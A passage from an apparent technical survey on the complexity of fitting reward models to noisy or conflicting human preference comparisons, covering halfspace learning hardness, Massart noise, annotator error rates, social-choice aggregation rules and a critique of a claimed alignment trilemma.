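Each answer that w violates is a point that the corresponding halfspace mislabels, so the share of violated answers is the halfspace's error on the sample. A standard theorem guarantees that, with on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² comparisons, every halfspace's error on the sample is within ε of its error on new comparisons. The w with the fewest violations therefore gives a halfspace whose error on new comparisons is within 2ε of the best halfspace's, as agnostic learning requires.

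Conversely, an efficient proper agnostic learner would let us efficiently find a halfspace that violates the fewest answers. Given n comparisons, we can run the learner with ε = 1/(2n) on the distribution D that picks one of them uniformly at random. Errors under D are multiples of 1/n, so a halfspace whose error is within 1/(2n) of the best violates as few answers as the best one.

Hard data sets for halfspaces can also be converted into hard sets of comparisons. A point x with a yes-or-no label becomes a comparison between a response with features (x, 1) and one whose features are all zero. The person prefers the first response if the label is "yes" and the second if it is "no".

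Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that finding the best halfspace is NP-hard. That left open whether an algorithm could efficiently come close to the best. Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, ruled this out for points with real coordinates. For every constant ε > 0, they proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases:

- some halfspace labels a fraction 1 − ε of the points correctly;
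- no halfspace labels more than a fraction 1/2 + ε correctly.

In independent work, Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved that, for any constants ε, δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a w that satisfies more than a 1/2 + δ fraction of the comparisons, even when some w satisfies a 1 − ε fraction and every coordinate is 0 or 1. For example, if some w satisfies 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding one that satisfies more than 5,100 on all such data, unless P = NP. Satisfying 5,000 is easy, because for any w, either w or −w satisfies at least half of the comparisons (ignoring ties).

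Linear fitting remains hard even when the true rule is simple. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proved the same gap for data in which a single AND of yes-or-no features matches a fraction 1 − ε of the labels.

An improper learner may return something other than a weight vector. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if the learner may return the sign of a polynomial of any constant degree. For learners that may return anything, Amit Daniely proved hardness in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. He assumed that no efficient algorithm can certify that every assignment to a large random system of equations modulo 2 satisfies only about half of the equations. Under this assumption,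 no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing, even when the best halfspace is almost perfect. In 2022 Stefan Tiegel reached a similar conclusion by assuming that a problem about lattices is hard.

### Noise models from easiest to hardest

All of these theorems allow wrong answers anywhere, including where they do the most harm. Restricting where errors can occur makes the problem easier. The table gives the guarantees that polynomial-time algorithms can offer for any distribution of comparisons. The negative results in the last two rows depend on computational assumptions.

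| Noise model | Chance that an answer is wrong | Efficient guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Known link function | A known function of the reward difference | Reward differences on compared pairs to any accuracy |
| Constant flip rate | The same η < 1/2 for every comparison | Error within ε of the best halfspace |
| Massart noise | Unknown and varying, but at most η < 1/2 | Error η + ε, and nothing below a constant multiple of η |
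| Arbitrary errors | Unrestricted | Nothing noticeably better than guessing |

The Bradley-Terry model is the usual known link function, and maximum likelihood handles it.

Under a constant flip rate, a judge who otherwise never errs gives the wrong answer with probability η, however easy the comparison. Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala found a polynomial-time algorithm for this case in 1996. The learner knows what the flips do to the loss on average, so it can subtract their effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Applied to a linear reward, with ℓ(w·z) for the loss on an answer, the corrected loss is

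[(1 − η) · ℓ(w·z) − η · ℓ(−w·z)] / (1 − 2η).

The learner sees the true answer with probability 1 − η and the flipped one with probability η. Averaging the corrected loss over both cases cancels the ℓ(−w·z) terms and leaves ℓ(w·z), the loss on the true answer. For the logistic loss, the correction subtracts a linear term, η/(1 − 2η) times w·z (0.125 w·z when η = 0.1), so the corrected loss is still convex. As η approaches 1/2, the divisor 1 − 2η approaches zero, and the correction magnifies chance fluctuations without limit.

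Under Massart noise, each comparison z has its own flip rate η(z), and the learner knows only that no rate exceeds η. Such data contain no more errors than data with a constant flip rate of η, and usually fewer, but they are harder to learn from because the learner doesn't know how much noise to correct for at each comparison. Polynomially many comparisons contain enough information to come within ε of the best halfspace, but for three decades nobody knew how to use that information efficiently. No known efficient algorithm could get the error down to even 49%, even when the rule was a simple OR of features and the noise bound was 1%.

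*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for this problem, with a guaranteed error of η + ε. When the true reward differences have a margin, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Give each answer a loss proportional to |w·z|: a penalty of (1 − λ)|w·z| if w violates the answer and a credit of λ|w·z| if w satisfies it, with λ slightly above η.
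2. Minimise the average loss over weight vectors of length at most 1. The problem is convex, so gradient descent solves it.
3. Find a threshold T such that the fitted w has an error of at most about η on comparisons with |w·z| ≥ T. Let w decide those comparisons.
4. Remove them and repeat on the rest until almost none remain.

The third step works because the average loss on a comparison equals |w·z| times the amount by which the error rate on that comparison exceeds λ. With the true weights, this loss is negative on every comparison, so the minimum total loss is also negative. The total can be negative only if the fitted w has an error rate below λ on some group of comparisons with large |w·z|.

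The output is a list of halfspaces with thresholds, which isn't a reward function. For example, a list could rank the response with more of feature 1 higher if the two responses differ by at least 1 on that feature, and otherwise rank the one with more of feature 2 higher. For a = (0, 0), b = (0.6, −1) and c = (1.2, −2), this list ranks a above b, b above c and c above a, so no scores can reproduce its predictions. Other researchers later found an efficient algorithm with the same guarantee that returns a single halfspace.

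An error of η + ε can be far from the best possible. If 1% of comparisons have a flip rate of 20% and people never err on the rest, the true weights mispredict 0.2% of answers, but the guarantee still allows an error of 20%. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, showed that efficient algorithms can't do much better if the Learning with Errors problem is hard. In that problem, a solver sees random vectors x of integers modulo q, each with a number y, and has to tell whether every y is x·s plus a small error for some hidden vector s, or every y is random. Cryptographers expect encryption schemes built on this problem to withstand quantum computers.

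The proof converts these samples into labelled points. The labels follow a halfspace with a little Massart noise if there is a hidden s, and otherwise are almost independent of the points, so that no hypothesis can predict them well. A good enough learner could distinguish the two cases. So if Learning with Errors takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time learner of any kind achieves an error below some constant multiple of η. This holds even when the best halfspace's error shrinks almost as fast as an inverse polynomial in the number of features. If errors were rarer than that, a sample large enough to learn from would usually contain none, and linear programming could find a halfspace that fits it.

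Later work has reduced the number of comparisons needed, but not the error. The 2019 algorithm needs on the order of 1/(γ³ε⁵) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, when every difference vector has length at most 1 and lies at least γ from the true hyperplane. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) reduces this number to close to the minimum.

### What a convex loss gives up

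Developers usually minimise the convex logistic loss instead of counting violations, and the fit runs as fast on contradictory data as on clean data. But the w that minimises the loss may not be the one with the fewest violations. For the four comparisons at the start of this section, the loss is smallest at about w = (1.51, 0.76). This vector violates the fourth answer and scores the second pair as an exact tie, so it gets two answers right, while (3, 2) gets three.

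The problem remains even with unlimited data. Suppose that a₁ is the best of three responses, a₂ is second and a₃ is worst, and that the reward model can give each response any score. People choose correctly between a₁ and a₂ 95% of the time. Response a₃ is long and hard to read, so people choose correctly only 60% of the time when comparing it with either of the others. This is Massart noise with η = 0.4, and the majority is right about every pair. If people compare the three pairs equally often, the logistic fit gives a₁, a₂ and a₃ scores of 0, −1.35 and −1.13, which puts a₃ above a₂. The Bradley-Terry formula treats lower agreement as a smaller difference in quality. It converts 95% agreement into a lead of 2.9 points and 60% into a lead of 0.4, so the comparisons with a₁ make a₃ look better than a₂. The direct comparisons of a₂ with a₃ favour a₂, but too weakly to correct the order. Choosing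 whichever of the six possible orders contradicts the fewest comparisons would give the right one.

Switching to another convex loss doesn't solve this in general. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) prove that for every decreasing convex loss there is a distribution with two features, margin γ and Massart noise at most η on which the minimiser mislabels at least a fraction min(η/(8γ), 1/2) of the points. For η = 0.1, this lower bound is a quarter of the points when γ = 0.05 and half when γ = 0.01. The bad distribution can depend on the loss, so a particular loss may still do well on a particular data set.

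To ignore a gross error, a loss has to level off as the violation grows, and a decreasing convex function can't do that. The logistic loss charges about 10 for an answer that contradicts a lead of 10 points. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use a loss that does level off. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded answer and e its chance of having been flipped, the loss is

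−ln((1 − e)p + e(1 − p)).

If the probability e that a label is wrong is 0.1, the loss on a comparison never exceeds 2.3. The method estimates e separately for each comparison from the responses' lengths, how predictable their text is under the language model, and the current reward gap. It alternates between updating these estimates and updating the policy. The loss is not convex, so the optimizer may stop at a poor local minimum, and the method's consistency guarantee assumes accurate estimates of e.

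### Distributions that restore efficiency

Much better guarantees are possible if the difference vectors follow a well-behaved distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite polynomial-time algorithms that, under Massart noise, come within ε of the best halfspace when the points are uniform on a sphere. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for Gaussian points. The exponent in its running time grows as the labels become more unbalanced, but a halfspace from comparisons passes through the origin, so each label covers half of the points and the running time is polynomial for any fixed η < 1/2.

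*Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) shows that learning halfspaces with arbitrary label errors (agnostic learning) is slow even when the points are Gaussian. If a sparse version of the noisy parity problem is hard, it takes time at least n to a power proportional to log(1/ε), which is not polynomial in both n and 1/ε. Awasthi, Balcan and Long gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, but it guarantees an error only within a constant factor of the best halfspace's.

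*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations consistent with this. The simulations concentrate label flips along a feature direction unrelated to the true preference, as a biased annotator might. With Gaussian features, the fitted reward still points in the right direction, and the methods behave as they do under random flips. Skewed features lack this protection, and the paper measures errors in direction separately for them. Developers can at least check their own difference vectors for skew before relying on a theorem that assumes Gaussian features.

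### How human annotators err

The most direct evidence of mislabelling comes from asking the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to rejudge 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own queries. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

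If each answer independently differs from a stable preference with probability e, two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The results then imply error rates of about 20% overall, 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. The sample is small, so the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The calculation also counts a real change of mind as an error.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a higher error rate on closer pairs, so these figures are consistent with it. But it also predicts almost no errors on easy pairs, with a rate of 0.7% for a lead of five points. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* points out that annotators also click carelessly or swap the two responses, which keeps the error rate on easy pairs from falling as low as the formula predicts.

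A constant flip rate looks less plausible. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a measurement process in which some items, annotators and contexts are systematically more prone to error, and Xu and colleagues likewise reject the idea that errors are independent of what people are judging. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of suspect labels in public data sets labelled by humans at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. All three estimates fall outside the 5% to 20% range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for most real annotation noise.

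However, Pan and colleagues' estimates are weak evidence about human error. They come from Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label when a trained classifier assigns it a low probability, and nobody rechecked the flagged labels. In a balanced two-way data set, the predictions of a classifier that had learned nothing would differ from about half of the labels, so the SHP figure may reflect the classifier's errors more than the annotators'. Some flagged labels may also reflect differences in people's values rather than mistakes.

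Massart noise allows for all of this variation, and Diakonikolas and colleagues name human annotation as one of its applications. Where a hypothesis contradicts the true preference, its error rate is at least 1 − 2η higher than that of the true weights. An algorithm with error η + ε therefore contradicts the true preference on at most (η + ε − OPT)/(1 − 2η) of comparisons, where OPT is the average flip rate. With rough values of η = 0.29 and OPT = 0.20 from the retest figures, this bound is a little over a fifth. An ordinary fit may do much better, because real annotators don't arrange their mistakes to hide a cryptographic secret, but no theorem guarantees this.

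Massart noise still requires people to judge every comparison correctly more often than not, which may be false. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two data sets of human ratings and found that annotators' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions and did not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The annotators rated single items rather than comparing pairs, and a reversed verdict doesn't show which majority was right. But if a bias towards, say, confident wording makes most people choose the worse response in some pairs, the flip rate for those pairs exceeds 1/2, and only the theory of arbitrary errors applies to them.

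The lower bound for Massart noise assumes one answer per comparison. A developer can instead spend her labelling budget on several answers per pair, as with Ge and colleagues' repeated questions, and take majority votes. Linear programming can fit these votes if the judges share the same preferences and err independently. By Hoeffding's inequality, for 10,000 pairs and a flip rate of at most 30%, about 170 answers per pair are enough to make all the votes correct with 99% probability. That is 1.7 million answers, which is expensive but still polynomial, so this approach avoids the hardness. If most people err in the same direction on a pair, extra answers make its majority vote more likely to be wrong.

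## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

The noise models so far assume that everyone's answers come from one set of true weights, so an answer that contradicts those weights is a mistake. But if 40% of people prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, they may simply want something different from the other 60%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard reward fitting treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When people disagree because their values differ, more data won't remove the disagreement, and the fitted reward is a compromise between those values.

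With only one answer per person, we can't distinguish error from disagreement. If everyone shares a preference but errs 40% of the time, the answers split 60 to 40, just as they would if 40% of people firmly held the opposite view. Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two cases. If errors are independent, people who err 40% of the time would repeat their first answer 52% of the time, while people with firm views would always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under some conditions on the population, two different comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences.

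Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to combine preferences, usually treats each person's ranking as correct for that person. The goal is to find a fair collective ranking, which is very hard to compute under some definitions of fairness.

### Kemeny's rule and the removal of cycles

In 1959, John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. If n(b ≻ a) is the number of voters who prefer b to a, a ranking's number of disagreements is the sum of n(b ≻ a) over all pairs in which it places a above b.

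Suppose seven people rank three responses. Three choose the order a, b, c; two choose b, c, a; and two choose c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b (5 to 2), b to c (5 to 2) and c to a (4 to 3), so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person is consistent. The order a, b, c has 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 pairwise disagreements with the seven rankings. The other five orders have between 10 and 13, so Kemeny's rule picks a, b, c.

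The same calculation can be done on a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it beats, labeled with the margin of victory: 3 for a → b, 3 for b → c and 1 for c → a. Any ranking disagrees with at least the minority on each pair, which gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 disagreements here, and each arrow it reverses adds that arrow's margin to the total. Applying Kemeny's rule therefore means finding a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, called a feedback arc set, with the smallest possible total margin. In the example, this set contains only c → a, with a margin of 1.

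When cycles are longer and overlap, removing one arrow can break several at once, and nobody knows a fast way to find the best combination of arrows to remove. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, and later work showed that it remains NP-hard with only four voters. This hardly matters for one prompt with a few responses, since nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, but it does matter when a developer wants a single ranking of thousands of responses.

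Good approximations exist if voters rank all the responses. The voter's ranking that disagrees least with the others has at most twice the disagreement of the best possible ranking. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman reduced this factor to 11/7, and Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed that, for any fixed ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of 1 + ε. If voters left many pairs uncompared, the best known guarantee is the one for the general feedback arc set problem, which gets worse as the number of responses grows.

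A cruder method sorts the responses by Borda score, the total number of wins over all voters and opponents. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved that the resulting ranking has at most five times the minimum disagreement. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks responses by Borda score if people compare all pairs equally often and each response's reward can be set independently. This is because each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number at the minimum of the loss, and predicted wins rise with the reward. Under these conditions, ordinary reward fitting approximates Kemeny's rule within a factor of five.

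The Bradley-Terry fit can still contradict a majority, as it did with the hard-to-read response in the previous section, and this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three of five people choose the order a, b, c and two choose b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b and to c, and Kemeny's rule ranks a first. But b wins seven pairwise comparisons and a wins six, because everyone prefers b to c, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks b first.

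### Rankings that a linear reward can produce

A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has ranked, so its scores can't all be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem linear social choice. The m candidates are responses with known feature vectors in d dimensions. Each voter has a private weight vector and submits the ranking that this vector produces. The aggregation rule receives only these rankings and must output a feasible ranking, meaning one that some weight vector w produces without ties.

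Feasible rankings can be rare. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three candidates, a, b and c, whose single feature equals 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A positive weight ranks them c, b, a and a negative weight ranks them a, b, c. No linear reward produces any of the other four orders, so b can never rank first, even if every voter puts it first.

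In general, the weight vectors fall into regions, as they did for mislabelled comparisons, and all the vectors in a region give the same ranking. The m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates create at most m^O(d) regions. Ten candidates can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but with three features at most 1,982 of those orders are feasible.

This makes an exact answer possible when d is small. A linear version of Kemeny's rule outputs the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements. For a fixed d, a computer can list every feasible ranking and count its disagreements in polynomial time. With 100 candidates and three features, there are at most 24.5 million rankings to check.

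No method can be fast for every d unless P = NP. This is because when each candidate has a feature of its own, every ranking is feasible and the linear rule becomes Kemeny's original rule, which is NP-hard to compute. Applying the linear rule means finding the weights that violate the fewest comparisons. The hardness results on mislabelled comparisons therefore also apply when people disagree, since the problem is the same whatever causes the conflicting answers.

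### Why common losses can overrule a unanimous vote

Ge and colleagues judge aggregation rules by two axioms.

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers a to b, the output ranks a above b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the output is that ranking.

Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, and every standard voting rule satisfies it when all rankings are available. Fitting a linear reward can provably violate both axioms. This holds for any loss that is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing in the size of the error, as long as the loss can fall below its value at a tie. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. The proof assumes complete rankings from everyone, so missing data doesn't cause the failure.

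The proof uses six candidates, but four are enough. In the following example, 75% of people have the weights (1, 2) and 25% have (−1, 0). The last column gives the scores from a logistic model fit to everyone's comparisons, which has weights w ≈ (0.55, 0.29).

| Candidate | Features | Score for the 75% | Score for the 25% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 1.40 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.85 |
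| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the fit ranks c above c′. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the ranking a, b, c′, c agrees with the majority on every pair and the weights (1, 2) produce that ranking.

This happens because a single weight vector has to fit all the comparisons. Each answer pulls w along its own difference vector, by an amount at most proportional to that vector's length. The difference vector between c and c′ is only 0.014 long, so even a unanimous vote on that pair barely moves w. The disputed pairs have difference vectors of length 1 or more, so they determine the direction of w. They also keep w from growing, as the reversed answer did in the earlier two-feature example.

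Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe how a fit under this limit on w prioritizes the comparisons with the greatest influence. In one of their examples, a fit with a cap on the length of w contradicts the preferences of the only voter.

The violation in the table does little harm, because the two groups see a difference of only 0.01 between c and c′. If c′ moves to (−0.1, 0.1), the fitted weights become about (0.29, 0.76) and the fit ranks c′ correctly. The theorem doesn't bound the loss in other cases or show how often real data produce a violation. Unanimity is also rare among large groups of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response that is worse on every principle could then get a higher reward.

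### A rule that satisfies both axioms

A developer could replace the individual answers on each pair with the majority's choice and fit a linear reward to those choices. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. It doesn't restore Pareto optimality, and neither does any other rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair.

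The proof uses a candidate with features (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) that beats each of eight others by majority. Each of the others has one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0. Under any linear reward, the majority's favourite scores at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, but one of the other candidates scores exactly that weight, so every linear reward ranks some candidate above the favourite. Whichever candidate the rule ranks above the favourite, some set of five voters has the same majorities but unanimously prefers the favourite to that candidate. The rule can't detect this because its input doesn't include the sizes of the majorities.

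Ge and colleagues therefore design a rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that also uses the unanimous preferences. The rule uses each candidate's Copeland score, which is the number of other candidates it beats by majority.

1. List all pairs on which the voters are unanimous.
2. For the top position, take the candidates in order of Copeland score. For each one, use a linear program to check whether some w ranks it first and respects every unanimous preference. Choose the first candidate that passes.
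3. Fill each later position in the same way, keeping the positions already filled.

Each check is a linear program with constraints of the form w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) ≥ 1, like those for consistent comparisons. For m candidates, the rule makes at most m(m + 1)/2 checks, so it runs in polynomial time. It solves at most 5,050 linear programs for 100 candidates and about two million for 2,000.

The Copeland rule can be computed quickly because it doesn't minimise total disagreement. The linear version of Kemeny's rule, which does, can violate Pareto optimality. But unlike the Copeland rule, it guarantees that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, combining the groups leaves that ranking unchanged.

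The guarantee also assumes that a linear reward produces each voter's ranking. If even one voter's ranking is feasible, it satisfies all the unanimous preferences, so the rule has at least one possible output. If no voter's ranking is feasible, as when everyone in the one-feature example ranks b first, the rule may have nothing to output. The rule also requires knowing, for every pair, which option the majority prefers and whether voters are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these by sampling, or first fitting a weight vector to each person's answers.

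### More flexible rewards or more balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can fail even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, rather than a linear function of fixed features. In their example, two thirds of the voters care only about the first of two features and one third only about the second. For degree k, they arrange k(k + 1) + 2 candidates so that the voters disagree on every pair except (0, 0) and (δ, δ), which are very close together. Everyone prefers (δ, δ), but the positions of the other candidates force the best-fitting polynomial to be close to −x − y, which ranks (0, 0) higher.

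They prove a similar failure of Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights, and conjecture that it extends to transformers of fixed size. Both proofs fix the reward class first, then choose enough candidates that the class cannot produce every ranking of them. They therefore don't cover a developer whose reward model has far more parameters than there are responses to compare. Even a linear reward can produce every ranking of m candidates if m is at most d + 1 and their d-dimensional feature vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on).

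Changing the data can help more than enlarging the model. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and assume that the difference vectors have equal length and cover all directions uniformly. Minimizing any convex, nondecreasing, differentiable loss that is bounded below and increasing at zero then satisfies Pareto optimality, provided that at least two voters differ. For a w of given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between w and that voter's weights. If w contradicts a unanimous preference, turning it towards that preference reduces every voter's loss, so w can't minimize the overall loss.

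A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is much harder with thousands of features. Both conditions matter, since Pareto optimality can fail when the directions are uniform but the lengths are unequal. The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution of comparisons rather than a finite sample.

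Pairwise majority consistency fails even in this ideal case, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. If 51% of people have one weight vector and 49% have another, the axiom requires the output to follow the 51% on every pair, and to switch entirely to the other group if the proportions reverse. A compromise between the two groups may be better.

### The smallest departure from linearity

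Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that any voter's ranking is feasible. They give each candidate c its own correction s(c), so that its reward is w·φ(c) + s(c), and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. In the one-feature example, w = 1 and s(b) = 1.001 give the order b, c, a.

Their method first removes cycles from the majority graph by sorting candidates by their number of majority wins and dropping every arrow that points up the list. This never drops a unanimous preference: if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has more wins. A single linear program then minimises the sum of |s(c)| subject to

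w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) + s(a) − s(b) ≥ η

for every remaining pair in which a beats b. The margin η is a small positive number, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. With 2,000 candidates and 768 features the program has 4,768 unknowns, and it has a solution for any set of rankings.

The total correction is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, because with w = 0 the corrections alone can space the candidates η apart. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need at least half of this, in which the features are so close together that w contributes little. Real data may need much less, since the bound allows for a linear part that is useless.

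The corrections exist only for candidates in the data, so a developer can't use them on new responses. A second version of the program therefore adds a penalty, with weight λ, for each pair on which w alone falls short of the margin. Ideally the penalty would count violations, but that requires an integer program, so Nasipuri and colleagues use a linear penalty on the size of the shortfall instead. This is a hinge loss on the majority's verdicts, so w alone isn't guaranteed to satisfy the axioms. The total correction in this version is at most (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋ however large λ is, where Δ is the greatest distance between the features of two compared candidates.

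They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups to deliberate on. For each of 500 questions, five people ranked four statements. The table gives the share of preferences that w alone reverses.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest correction | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
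| Correction plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Violations fell from 17.51% to 1.39%. The reported reduction of 16.12% is in percentage points; the relative reduction is 92%. The total correction was about 0.002 in the first program, with η = 10⁻⁵. Since people compared statements only within a question, corrections alone would have needed to total at most 0.02, so the linear part replaced roughly nine tenths of the correction.

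But the comparison is biased toward the new method, because the linear programs fit the majority's verdicts and the test counts violations of those same verdicts, while the Bradley-Terry loss of Ge and colleagues fits every individual vote. The test also uses the same pairs as the fit. With at most 3,000 pairs and 768 weights, a close fit is weak evidence that w would match the majority on new questions. A logistic fit to majority labels, tested on questions left out of the fit, would be a fairer baseline.

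### The claimed alignment trilemma

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that no method of training on human feedback can be representative of a large population, computationally tractable and robust all at once. They define these three properties as follows.

- A policy is ε-representative if its estimated value differs from the population's average value for it by at most ε.
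- A method is tractable if it needs polynomially many samples and polynomially many computing steps.
- A policy is δ-robust if, for a perturbation drawn at random from some set, the population's average value stays above a threshold V_min with probability at least 1 − δ.

The paper claims that achieving ε < 0.01 and δ < 0.001 for a global population takes on the order of 2^d computing steps, where d is the "context dimensionality". The abstract presents this as proven, but the paper contains no proof, and its limitations section refers to "our complexity sketches".

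One of the argument's two main premises, that the number of samples must grow with the population, is false under its own definition of representativeness. If values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 26,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average value of a given policy to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. For a million policies fixed in advance, about 96,000 people are enough. The definition also sets no requirement concerning minorities. A policy that 90% of people value at 1 and 10% at 0 counts as perfectly representative if its estimated value is 0.9.

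The other premise is that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general. This is plausible, but the paper's definition of robustness concerns random perturbations, not the worst one. If a policy passes 4,603 independent random tests, its failure probability is below 0.001 with 99% confidence, assuming each test measures the average value correctly. The definition also doesn't fix the threshold V_min, and if V_min is low enough, every policy is robust. So the trilemma doesn't follow from the definitions without a further condition tying V_min to the best achievable value.

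This leaves the narrower claim that a method that had to find the best policy against the worst perturbation in an arbitrary set would face an NP-hard problem. This doesn't establish an exponential lower bound, or rule out good approximations and restricted sets of perturbations, which Sahoo and colleagues recommend.

Their concern about who gives the feedback is better founded. They write that developers typically collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from annotators with similar backgrounds. The estimate of 26,500 people doesn't apply to such data because it assumes random sampling from the whole population. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool wouldn't remove the bias.

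## How the form of the hypothesis changes the cost of fitting it

Most of the fits so far have involved finding a weight vector. A developer can also write a reward or a safety rule as a list of conditions, an order of priorities or a neural network. The form affects how long the fit takes, even when every label is correct.

### Three lists of checks

Suppose a reviewer accepts a behaviour if it passes every check on at least one of three lists, and a learner must learn this rule from labelled behaviours. Each check is a yes-or-no feature, so the rule is an "or" of three "ands". Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules properly, meaning with a hypothesis of the same form. They also showed that an improper learner can learn them in polynomial time by using an "and" of many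 short "ors" as its hypothesis.

The hardness proof turns graph colouring, an NP-hard problem, into a set of labelled behaviours. The problem is to give each point of a graph one of three colours so that no line connects two points of the same colour. Each point becomes a check, and the data contain an acceptable behaviour that fails only that check. For each line, the data contain an unacceptable behaviour that fails only the checks for the two points it connects.

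For example, four points joined by the lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 can be validly coloured with points 1 and 4 red, point 2 blue and point 3 green. Each colour then has a list of the checks for the points that are not that colour.

| List | Points of this colour | Checks on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Blue | 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

The rule accepts the behaviour that fails only check 1, because the red list omits that check. It rejects the behaviour that fails checks 1 and 2, because each list omits only the checks of its own colour, and these two have different colours, so no list omits both. The same reasoning applies to the other labels.

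Conversely, any three lists that fit the labels give a valid colouring. The behaviour that fails only check i is acceptable, so it passes at least one list, and that list can't contain check i. Point i gets the colour of the first list that this behaviour passes. If a line connected two points of the same colour, that colour's list would omit both checks, so the rule would accept the behaviour that fails only those two checks, which is labelled unacceptable. Lists that require some check to fail need a small extra step. If lines connect all six pairs of the four points, no valid colouring exists, so no three lists fit the labels.

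A fast proper learner could therefore colour graphs. We would run it on examples drawn uniformly from this data set with a small enough ε, as in the argument about agnostic learners of halfspaces. If a colouring exists, the learner probably returns lists that fit every example, and we can read the colouring off them. If none exists, any lists it returns will get at least one example wrong, which we can check quickly.

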